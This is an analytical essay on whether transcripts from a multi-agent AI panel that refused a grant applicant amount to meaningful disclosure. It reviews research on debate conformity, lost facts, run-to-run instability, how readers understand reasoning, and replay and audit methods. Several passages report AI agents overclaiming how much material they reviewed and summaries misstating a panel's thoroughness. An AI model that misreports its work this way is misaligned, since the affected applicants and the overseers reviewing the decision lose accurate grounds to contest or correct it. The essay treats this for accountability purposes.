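Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, report much better results from debate. Their agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Teams of three discussed one character at a time. The share of four-character puzzles solved rose from 17 per cent before the debate to 69 per cent after it, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3 to 36 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation, because the comparison did not include agents working alone for as long. Some may also come from a stronger model, which could break ties.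 But logic puzzles suit debate, since agents can check each other's arguments step by step.

Even here, a wrong majority was hard to shift. Agents that started a round in a wrong majority ended on the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time with the model that recovered most often, and 3.6 per cent with the one that recovered least often. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97 per cent of the time. A correct lone assessor's chance of persuading the others seems to depend heavily on which model the supplier uses.

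Agents may also abandon a correct view because of what they think the others believe. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should allow a suspicious transfer, block it or send it for review. Four agents first decided privately. They then read comments that hinted at what the group favoured without reporting any vote, decided again, and guessed what the others had privately chosen.

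Accuracy fell in all nine models. In the worst case, Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 77.0 to 29.2 per cent. In 47.3 per cent of scenarios, at least three of the four Qwen agents were right in private, but at most one was right afterwards. The figure for Gemini-2.5-Flash was 9.8 per cent. When the researchers showed the agents one another's private decisions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy recovered to 77.1 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B became slightly less accurate than it had been after the comments alone.

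The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so this experiment shows what misleading comments can do but doesn't measure how often agents produce them. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether false beliefs about the group caused the wrong decisions. Their advice to preserve each agent's private first judgement is still sensible, because without that record nobody can tell whether a panel reached agreement through argument or just followed a hint.

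Designers can reduce the problem by changing the agents' instructions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in other models' answers. When the agents sought consensus, a strong model often gave up its correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. The pairs did better when each model was told to supply evidence the other had missed and to support its claims with exact quotations. If a supplier tells its assessors to reach agreement, Ms A should give their agreement less weight.

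### Facts that drop out of the discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happens to evidence as agents talk. The researchers took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news topics, broke the background of each into short factual statements, and used a model to mark the ones that could change a reader's judgement. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position for or against. After every round, they checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

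Before the discussion, the agents could repeat nearly all the important facts. After three rounds, between 21.7 and 72.4 per cent of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could talk to each other. With GPT-4.1 on the news topics, 67.8 per cent disappeared during an open discussion, compared with 19.2 per cent when the agents wrote for three rounds without interacting. The facts that remained tended to be more general than the ones that disappeared.

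Ms A's best point is a specific fact that could easily be lost in this way. An agent might note in its first opinion that her former employer paid her, in a single month, wages it had owed her for much longer. By the end, the agents might write only that she "received income above the limit", which is true but misleading. A chair that wrote its summary from the closing messages would pass this version on to the council.

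In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. A group of agents then discussed the cases and got 19.2 per cent of them wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute these errors to lost facts, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The selection also guaranteed the single model a perfect score, though it might have got some of the cases wrong on a second attempt.

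An agent may also stop mentioning a fact because everyone has accepted it, and any group has to condense what it discusses. People who checked the labels agreed only moderately on which facts were important. But the difference between agents that talked and agents that didn't is large enough to suggest that discussion itself removes detail.

### When the same panel decides differently

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, asked whether a committee would reach the same result if it discussed the same case again. They ran committees of five agents through 12 policy scenarios, on subjects such as immigration, health coverage and climate, for 20 rounds each, and repeated most configurations 20 times. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Small numerical differences between the computers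 that run a model can still change its output at that setting, although many users expect identical answers.

After each round, they averaged the five agents' preferences over the options and measured how far apart the repeated runs were. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that distance, D, from round 3 to round 20:

log D(t) ≈ a + λt

Here t is the round number, a is a constant and λ is the rate at which the runs move apart. If λ is positive, the gap grows by a roughly constant percentage each round. In one health scenario, λ was 0.0221 when the agents were copies of one model with no roles. It rose to 0.0541 when the copies had roles, such as defending individual rights, and to 0.0947 when the committee used different models without roles. Over the 17 rounds, these rates multiply the gap by about 1.5, 2.5 and 5.

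Two runs can diverge and still end with the same choice, so a high λ doesn't mean that the decision will change. Shimao and colleagues also reported the decisions for one immigration scenario. When the agents had roles, 9 of the 20 runs ended with a decision other than the most common one. All 20 runs agreed when the agents had no roles, and all agreed again when only the chair lost its role, which was to draw the discussion together. The chair had changed its preferred option more often than any other agent.

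Roles do not always make a committee less stable. Across all 12 scenarios with a single model, adding roles raised λ in six and lowered it in six. The researchers also designed the options to be about equally attractive, and the agents argued for twenty rounds. Ms A's assessors reply once and have a rule to apply, so their decisions may be much more stable, but the council can't know without running her case again.

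Suppose the panel were run twenty times with the same form, prompts and software, and approved the applicant in nine of them. The transcript of a run that refused her would still explain how that discussion ended in a refusal, but not why she was refused rather than approved, because the same inputs also led to approvals, presumably with equally fluent reasons. No single transcript could show that her refusal was close to chance, which would be the most important fact about it.

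Human committees might also decide differently on another day, and people still accept their reasons. That is reasonable when the rules allow either result and the reasons are good, since good reasons can justify a decision even if they don't fully explain it. It is less reasonable here, because the question of whether back pay counts as income should have one answer under the scheme, and an applicant's rent shouldn't depend on which answer the assessors happen to reach that day.

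### What the transcript still shows

Despite these faults, the transcript has an advantage over one model's account of its own answer, which can leave out things that influenced the model. A complete transcript, together with the prompts, contains everything each agent received from the others. It can't show how an assessor used a message, but it can rule out some explanations. If the supplier had given the bank statements only to the second assessor and nobody had quoted them, the other two could not have relied on them.

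People can also find faults in these transcripts. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance and ethics. They sorted the faults into categories such as ignored corrections, premature agreement and suppression of a correct minority. Three annotators each examined a sample of 200 discussions and agreed fairly well on which faults were present, with an overlap of 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones, where 1 is complete agreement.

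The annotators were explaining failures, but Ms A would not know whether her panel had failed. Finding a fault would not prove that it had, because Pitre and colleagues found at least one in 91.2 per cent of the discussions that ended correctly. A mistaken view of the problem that persisted throughout the discussion would be stronger evidence, since it appeared in 60 per cent of the failures and 8 per cent of the successes. If one in five panel decisions were wrong, about 65 per cent of the discussions with that fault would have ended in a wrong decision. The model that assigned these labels was not told the outcomes, but it may have recognised some wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference between failures and successes.

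If a single model had decided Ms A's application, its answer might have said that her income was over the limit, and she would have had no sign that anyone could see it differently. The panel's transcript shows her that the assessors disagreed about both conditions. If they mentioned the overdue wages in their first opinions and never again, she can find the message where they stopped. She can't prove that mentioning the wages again would have changed a vote. But the votes don't raise the same doubts about faithfulness as the assessors' reasons, because the chair counted the votes and the count determined the result.

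## What people understand when they read a reasoning record

Ms A may read the last message that mentions her overdue wages without noticing that it matters. Whether the record helps anyone find errors, as premise 4 requires, depends on who reads it. Ms A might read it alone, go through it with a welfare adviser who knows the scheme, or give it to a specialist who can also rerun the panel.

Most of the relevant experiments tested people in roughly Ms A's position when she reads alone, but with much less at stake. None of the studies cited here tested people who had actually been refused something by a system.

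### Which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning led to a later one. They had two models solve 15 school arithmetic problems, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether later sentences changed. Eighty graduates each answered 50 questions, in which they had to pick from four sentences the one whose deletion had changed a later sentence.

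Readers picked the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40 per cent of the time. So if Ms A and a friend agree on which sentence decided her case, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

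The test is harsh, though, because a reader can understand the reasoning and still fail. In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote at one point that each sprint is 60 metres. That statement depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier one that gave the distance. The distance was also in the question, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted that earlier sentence. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance would have understood the arithmetic but failed to predict what the model would write next. Ms A needs to know which facts and rules led to a vote, and that may be easier to judge.

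Readers may not even agree on what was important. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes read reasoning in six formats and picked the step that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

### Mistakes a reader can check

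The same people did much better when they had to find a mistake. Lim and colleagues planted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, readers found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and reported an error in 7.7 per cent of the sound examples. With the format they liked best, in which the model sets out a plan and then carries it out, those figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent.

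These percentages are rough because each reader judged only one example in each format. The examples were also short, about four steps each, and the readers knew to look for mistakes. Still, people who can't tell how a text produced an answer may be quite good at telling whether a short argument is correct. Ms A could probably spot a wrong date or a payment an assessor had counted twice, because she can check the record against her own bank statements.

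She is in a worse position when she can't check the answer herself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave eight very hard science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer, to five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group saw different material with the answers, and the participants judged whether each answer was correct.

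| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for readers who saw a one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, but each figure rests on about a hundred judgements, so the four-point rise in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. Even the best groups were right only about three times in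 five.

The readers also rated whether the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0 per cent of responses, the highest share, and the full reasoning in 56.5 per cent, the lowest. Yet a different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI had reached its answer. Ms A might similarly feel that a fluent letter from the chair agent explained her refusal better than the transcript did.

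### Explanations that reassure

An explanation may have this effect even without any content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people with IT backgrounds used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who received no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who received empty reasons did, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and so did four of the ten who received real reasons. The two groups that received explanations also reported similar levels of trust.

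Groups of ten are too small to settle much, and a later experiment found the opposite. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. Ms A has her own view too, so a line about the panel's "careful consideration" may reassure her less than the diet app reassured people planning someone else's lunch. But the line might persuade an applicant who already doubts her case to give up, and neither experiment tested anything like that.

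A poor explanation can also lead people to trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. An odd-looking transcript could therefore lead Ms A to appeal against a correct refusal.

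More detail sometimes lowers trust too. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence behind each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. Its 26 users trusted the AI moderately less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. People who received full explanations trusted the system less than people who received none, although it deserved their trust. The researchers suspect the explanations were too long or complicated.

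In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. The experiment was small, and the researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that explanations can improve people's judgement as well as their confidence.

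These results make it risky to judge a disclosure by asking applicants whether they trust the panel more, because a council could raise reported trust with a letter that explains nothing and lower it with an honest transcript.

### How a divided panel affects its reader

A reader of a panel's record sees several opinions and how many agents held each one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 348 people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and could change each one after reading the AIs' predictions and reasons.

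People tended to follow unanimous panels, even when the panels were wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60 per cent of the time when one AI dissented from a wrong majority. Dissent also made people less likely to correct their own mistakes. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was split. A visible split seems to make people rely more on their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is good. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

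The AIs in this experiment were simple statistical models that did not communicate with one another, and a language model put their reasons into words. A unanimous refusal would probably discourage Ms A most, even though Batra and colleagues found that debate makes unanimous mistakes more common.

If Tsuchiya and Baba's result applies to her case, learning that her panel split two to one would make her more willing to trust her own view that she qualifies.

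### Reading with an adviser

A welfare adviser's main advantage is knowing the scheme. People in the experiments found mistakes that they had the means to check, and an adviser can check more. Ms A knows when the wages were due, but she may not know how the scheme treats overdue pay or whether the council counted such pay for another applicant last month. An adviser who had each assessor's findings could also notice, without knowing anything about language models, that both conditions had majority support.

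However, legal training does not make every kind of explanation usable. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed GDPR experts several explanations of why an automated system had refused someone a loan. Some explanations ranked the factors that had influenced the result, while others gave a rule or described similar applicants who would have got the loan. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

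Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful or for contesting it. One expert wrote that "it does not seem possible to build up a coherent argument" from a chart of the system's most influential factors alone. But a small majority thought the examples of successful applicants would help a customer contest the refusal, though not check whether it was lawful or fair. One expert could imagine these examples making a customer happy but saw no productive way to use them to assess the risk of discrimination.

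The group was small, and the questionnaire asked them to answer as the bank's own legal consultant, which is nearly the opposite of an adviser's role. They also saw charts, tables and rules, not reasoning written by agents. Several said they would have preferred plain text, so a transcript might suit them better. But State and colleagues did not test whether the experts could find a mistake. It is still untested whether an adviser with a panel's transcript would catch more wrongful refusals than one with only the letter.

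### A specialist who can rerun the panel

A specialist has a better option than guessing from the text which message mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached that answer:

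importance of a step = P(final answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − P(final answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning twice raised the possibility of an error. The two passages looked alike, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. In one small model's work on mathematics problems, fewer than one step in forty changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points.

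The researchers then had other language models judge from the text alone which steps had mattered. The best model not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed, or a sixth on a set of new problems. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 per cent when it was right.

The better result on wrong answers offers only limited encouragement to someone whom a panel has wrongly refused. Du, Hoyle and colleagues point out that the decisive step in wrong solutions was often the one that simply stated the answer, which is easy to pick out and explains little. The judges were also models, not people, and all the problems were mathematical. The result applies most directly to a specialist who asks a language model to find the turning point in Ms A's transcript, and the specialist should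 treat the reply as a guess.

The specialist could apply the same measurement to the panel, using messages instead of steps. Ms A's transcript has only seven messages. Suppose the supplier restarted the discussion 50 times from just before the second assessor's reply and 50 times from just after it. If the panel refused in half of the first set of runs and nearly all of the second, that would show that the reply made refusal more likely, even if it looked routine. The specialist would need the supplier's cooperation, the original prompts and the same version of the model, but not the private reasoning.

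People who build multi-agent systems also want this kind of access, at least for themselves. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who both built such systems and used them at work. Their ideas of transparency differed. Developers wanted to trace what each agent knew and did, so they could find bugs or reproduce a result. Users wanted a clear account of what the system could and couldn't do, perhaps with the agents' messages laid out like a group chat. Those concerned with compliance wanted a trail of how an answer came about and what data went into it.

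Ms A doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The "users" in the interviews worked with the system, as a council officer would, and the researchers did not interview anyone affected by a decision. Her specialist would want what the developers wanted, but for a different purpose.

The catch-22 in the title came from one interviewee, who said that organisations need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but before adopting it they mainly want proof that it works, so transparency can wait. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If Ms A's council bought its panel with the same priorities, it might not ask for a full record until after she complained, which could be too late to rerun her case.

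## How to tell meaningful disclosure from performative disclosure

A council that kept everything could still disclose it in a way that didn't help Ms A, for example by sending it after her deadline for a review. Disclosure is meaningful if it relates to the decision the council actually made, someone can check whether it is true, its reader can use it, and an error in the decision can lead to a remedy. Disclosure that looks like an account of the decision but fails any of these conditions is performative, even if the council meant well.

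### Why disclosure has to meet all four conditions

Suppose the chair agent writes to Ms A that her landlord did not sign her form. The letter is clear and accurate, she can check it against her own copy, and an officer would reopen the case if she had in fact sent a signed page. But no assessor had noticed the missing signature, so it played no part in the decision. If she got the signature and applied again, the panel could refuse her for the same reasons.

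A scheme with a fixed budget could fail in a different way. The council might tell Ms A that the panel ranked her application 41st and that the money ran out after the 40th. This is the real reason, she understands it, and an officer would pay her if the ranking were wrong. But the council lets nobody outside the panel see the scores, so nobody can find out whether the ranking is wrong or even invented.

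The council could also send Ms A the whole record as the supplier's software stores it, with the prompts repeated before every message and each document replaced by a string of codes. Everything in the file would concern her case, a specialist could verify it, and a review officer would act on any mistake. But Ms A has only three weeks and no specialist to help her, so she couldn't use it. Whether disclosure is usable depends on who receives it, and the same file could be meaningful disclosure to an auditor with the right software.

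Finally, suppose she receives a one-page table of the assessors' findings and sees at once that most of them thought she met each condition. She can check the page against the stored votes. But under the scheme's rules, no officer or court can reopen the panel's vote. By Bovens's definition, the council has informed her but is not accountable to her.

A new decision by an officer who is free to disagree with the panel would be enough of a remedy, even if the applicant still didn't receive the grant. Running the same panel again would be a poor remedy because it would count the votes in the same way.

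### Making a claim that someone can check

The council's letter refers to "careful consideration by the assessment panel". Nobody can check this, because the council has not said what careful consideration involves. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts a method from professional auditing to fix this kind of problem. Before anyone looks at the evidence, whoever makes a claim about an agent has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

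The main example is a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one such email in a chat window. But the firm's policy requires permission from a separate server, and that server issued none. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to show that its records cover every such email from the period and that each one had permission. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is "undecidable" and the auditor states which record is missing.

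Ms A's council could make this kind of claim about its panel by saying that in March, under version 3 of the scheme's rules, every assessor received the applicant's form and bank statements and recorded a finding on each condition before reading the other opinions. The supplier's log of what it sent to the model would show whether most of this is true, and the council could compare that log with its own log of the documents it released.

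A claim that an officer reviews every refusal needs similar treatment. An entry in the panel software showing that an officer clicked "approve" is weak evidence. A separate log showing that the officer opened the bank statements and spent ten minutes on the case is stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even complete records can't show what an approver understood. They also say their method can't check rules that depend on interpreting meaning, so it could establish that the assessors received Ms A's account of her father's illness but not that they gave it fair weight.

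### Six forms of disclosure

The table applies the four conditions to six things the council could offer Ms A. The last column assumes that a review officer can change the result.

| Form | Does it relate to the actual decision? | Can someone check it? | Can Ms A use it? | Can an error lead to a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Yes, though the assessors' reasons may leave out what influenced them | Yes, if it includes the prompts and settings | Hardly, without an adviser | Yes, if she finds the error in time |
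| Model-written summary | Not reliably | Only against the transcript | Yes | Seldom, and it may lead her to the wrong argument |
| Statement of reasons with the vote and dissent | Yes, for how the votes produced a refusal | Yes, against the stored findings and her own documents | Yes | Yes, it gives her a specific ground |
| Counterfactual | Only if someone has tested it | Yes, by replay | Yes, mainly for a later application | Sometimes, but it does not show whether the council applied its rules correctly |
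| Replay test on request | It concerns how the panel tends to treat her application, not the one run that refused her | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, with help in choosing what to change | Yes, if the reviewer accepts it as evidence |
| Audit by an independent body that sees everything | It concerns the whole scheme, and her case only if the auditor examines it | By the auditor, whom she has to trust | Indirectly | Yes for later applicants, but perhaps too late for her |

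The statement with the vote and dissent is the most useful to someone reading without help. It could be four sentences long: "One assessor found that you met both conditions. One counted your back pay as income, which put you 40 euros over the limit. One thought you could have kept your job. The system counted this as two votes to one against you." Ordinary software could fill in these sentences from the assessors' recorded findings, so no language model could make the reasoning sound better than it was. The statement can still be incomplete, because an assessor may have recorded a respectable finding but voted for some other reason.

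A model-written summary is just as easy to read but much less safe, because it loses facts and may misreport how thorough the panel was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 774 cases in which an agent had reviewed only part of its material, and sorted them by whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed to have covered everything. If the chair wrote "the panel examined all the applicant's bank statements", that might be wrong, and Ms A could not tell.

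One way to test a summary is to remove one of its sources and generate it again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes this "knockout" test for software that summarises public debates. If the council removed the second assessor's messages and the chair still wrote that Ms A's income was too high, the sentence probably came from somewhere else. The proposal would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each person would get three challenges per round, and people with minority views would get more. The design has not yet been tested, and Ms A took no part in the panel's discussion. But the council could adapt the idea by letting her mark any sentence in its letter, and an officer would then have to show her the finding that supports it.

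### A counterfactual about 40 euros

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that a counterfactual could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. An organisation can provide one without disclosing how its model works. Ms A, for example, might be told, "If your income had been 40 euros lower, you would have qualified."

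That sentence would serve the last of these aims well. She could wait a month, reapply without the back pay in her statements, and perhaps receive the grant. The sentence is much less useful for contesting the refusal, because it implies that the income limit was the only obstacle and that the panel had measured her income correctly, when two of the three assessors thought her income was already under the limit.

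Other counterfactuals are also true. She would probably have qualified if she had lost her job because her employer closed, rather than leaving it to care for her father. If the council can choose which counterfactual to send her, it can pick the one that is hardest to dispute. It should send at least one for each ground on which an assessor voted against her.

The council shouldn't ask the chair agent to make up the figure. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could say what change to the input would have altered their answer. The models usually proposed changes so large that they were bound to work, which is like telling Ms A that she would have qualified with no income at all. When they were asked for the smallest change that would work, their explanations became unreliable. The paper also found that the models did not try to predict their own behaviour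 unless told to, and that telling them to made no significant difference. Instead, somebody has to run the panel on the altered application and check the result.

### A replay test with invented figures

Running the altered application once isn't enough, because the result might have changed even without the alteration. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an unchanged evaluation in which a language model judged the answers of two closely matched systems, and the outcome differed for 21.2 per cent of the individual questions. Other tasks give steadier results. When *Quantifying Overclaiming* had a model classify each of its 774 cases eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 per cent of them. The council would have to measure how consistent its own panel's decisions are.

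*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how to build this into a test. The researchers collected failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop, where the tasks included refunds and product recalls. Another model read each failed run and replaced one of the agent's actions, and the agent then continued from that point five times. The researchers also restarted the agent five times from the same point with its original action, and counted only the difference in success between the two sets of runs. They call the runs with the original action a placebo because they measure how often the agent would have recovered without help.

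The same logic applies to a fact in Ms A's application:

effect of a fact = refusal rate with the fact − refusal rate without it

Suppose the supplier runs the panel 200 times on her original application and 200 times on each of four altered versions. All figures in this table are invented.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 164 | 82% |
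| Without the back pay | 58 | 29% |
| Job lost because the employer closed | 48 | 24% |
| Both changes | 4 | 2% |
| Different surname | 160 | 80% |

Removing the back pay lowers the refusal rate by 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. If the council's letter had cited her income, the test would support that reason. If the letter had instead cited the landlord's missing signature, and adding the signature left the refusal rate at about 82 per cent, the council would have to withdraw its explanation.

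But a letter that cited only her income would still mislead her, because changing why she left her job lowers the refusal rate by 58 points. The effects of the two changes made separately add up to 111 points, but making both together lowers the rate by only 80, because the panel needs two votes to refuse her and removing either objection is usually enough to prevent a refusal.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with the same difficulty in agents that fail only when two steps both go wrong. Testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible. The solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor contributes over every order in which one could remove them. With two factors there are only two orders:

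back pay = ½ × [(82 − 29) + (24 − 2)] = 37.5 points

leaving her job = ½ × [(82 − 24) + (29 − 2)] = 42.5 points

These add up to 80. With these invented figures, the letter that mentioned only income would leave out slightly more than half of the explanation.

The surname result is harder to interpret. With a margin of 8 points, a difference of 2 points could mean that the surname has no effect or that it raises the refusal rate by nearly 10 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,000 runs of each version. The council might reasonably decline to do that for one applicant, but it could spread the runs over many old applications and publish the result.

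If the supplier could make the panel fully repeatable, all 200 runs on the original application would give the same result, and the test would look far more certain than it is. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, built a committee whose exact reruns were identical. They then gave it 20 versions of each policy scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes, all with the same facts and options. The wording alone often changed the final decision. A replay test should therefore include harmless rewordings of Ms A's form in both groups of runs. Otherwise the supplier could mistake the effect of editing the text for the effect of removing the back pay.

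The test also can't determine whether a fact ought to count. It may show that the back pay led to most refusals, but the review officer has to decide whether overdue wages are income under the scheme. The test also shows how the panel usually treats her application, whereas her refusal came from a single run. If the refusal rate for the original application were close to 50 per cent, an officer should decide the case afresh.

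Replay compares well with asking an expert or another model to read the record and find the decisive moment. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best models that judged from the transcript identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time. But newer models are good at suggesting what to test. In the experiment by Canale and Soulis, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, chose replacement actions that raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. Ms A's adviser could ask a model which facts to change, then use replay to check whether the model was right.

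### What one file cannot show

Suppose a surname like Ms A's raises an applicant's risk of refusal from 20 to 25 per cent. Of every 100 such applicants, the panel refuses five who would otherwise have received a grant. Each of the 25 refusals may come with an ordinary reason, and nobody can tell from the files which five those are. A single file can't reveal a difference between groups because it contains no comparison.

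In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lawsuit alleging that its hiring software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including over 200 qualified applicants. Rana (2026), in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, a paper for the digital rights group Masaar, points out that a rejected applicant typically doesn't know whether anyone read the application, which version of the software assessed it or why it failed. Even someone who suspects discrimination has to get the evidence from the organisation that built or bought the tool.

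The iTutorGroup rule was a simple cut-off, so anyone who could read the program would have found it. Finding a tendency in a language model is harder and takes more cases. With 100 applicants in each group, 25 refusals in one and 20 in the other could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, 250 refusals against 200 would be hard to explain by chance, though differences in the groups' circumstances might still account for the gap. Replaying the cases with the surnames swapped would remove that doubt.

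An auditor who can see every file may also find improper grounds by reading a random sample. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 per cent of refusals rest on a ground the council has not disclosed, and that the auditor always recognises one. The chance that a single file is clean is 0.95, so the chance that 60 random files include at least one bad one is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or about 95 per cent

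Sixty files is a modest amount of reading, but the auditor may not recognise every bad file, because an assessor can be influenced by something it never writes down. If only a quarter of the bad files show any sign, the chance of finding one among 60 files falls to about 53 per cent, and the auditor would need to read 239 to get back to 95 per cent. If a ground affects 1 per cent of refusals and always leaves a sign, the auditor would need to read 299 files for the same 95 per cent chance.

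An audit that finds nothing can also miss dozens of affected people. If the council refuses 1,000 people a year and an auditor reads 60 files and finds them all clean, that is good evidence that the undisclosed ground affects fewer than about 50 people, but it could still affect 30 or 40. This estimate is valid only if the auditor, not the council, selects the files, and draws them at random from a complete list.

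### What the council and its supplier have to keep

None of these checks can work without good records. To rerun Ms A's case, the supplier needs the model and its version, the exact prompts it sent, the settings, the documents the agents retrieved, the order in which the agents spoke, and the scheme's rules in force at the time. A reviewer also needs the messages, each assessor's findings and the votes. As Jankov and Piernot point out, the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold this evidence.

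A transcript alone can be misleading because an agent may not have received all of it. When a discussion gets long, the software may condense the earlier part to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this could delete an earlier user instruction. If the software cut the sentence about overdue wages before the third assessor read the discussion, the full transcript would mislead Ms A about what that assessor knew. The supplier should therefore log what each agent received as well as what the others sent. The paper recommends recording the task, the origin of the inputs and the returned result whenever one agent passes work to another.

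Even a careful record of settings can be incomplete. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs by an agent that used simulated apps. They re-executed the code the language model had written during each run, without calling the model again. With the settings they could reconstruct, 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

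Most of the mismatches were small differences in printed text, and 66 of the 71 runs reached the same final database and test result without the reset. That would be enough for some purposes, but in a panel of agents the next agent reads the printed text, so a small difference could grow.

Replay also depends on the model still being available, so a version number is of little use once the developer has withdrawn that version. Shah notes that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed gives exactly the same output when it is run again on the same input, unlike one on a shared commercial server. A supplier that used such a local model could keep a copy for as long as people can appeal. A supplier that rents its model should run any replay test before the developer replaces it.

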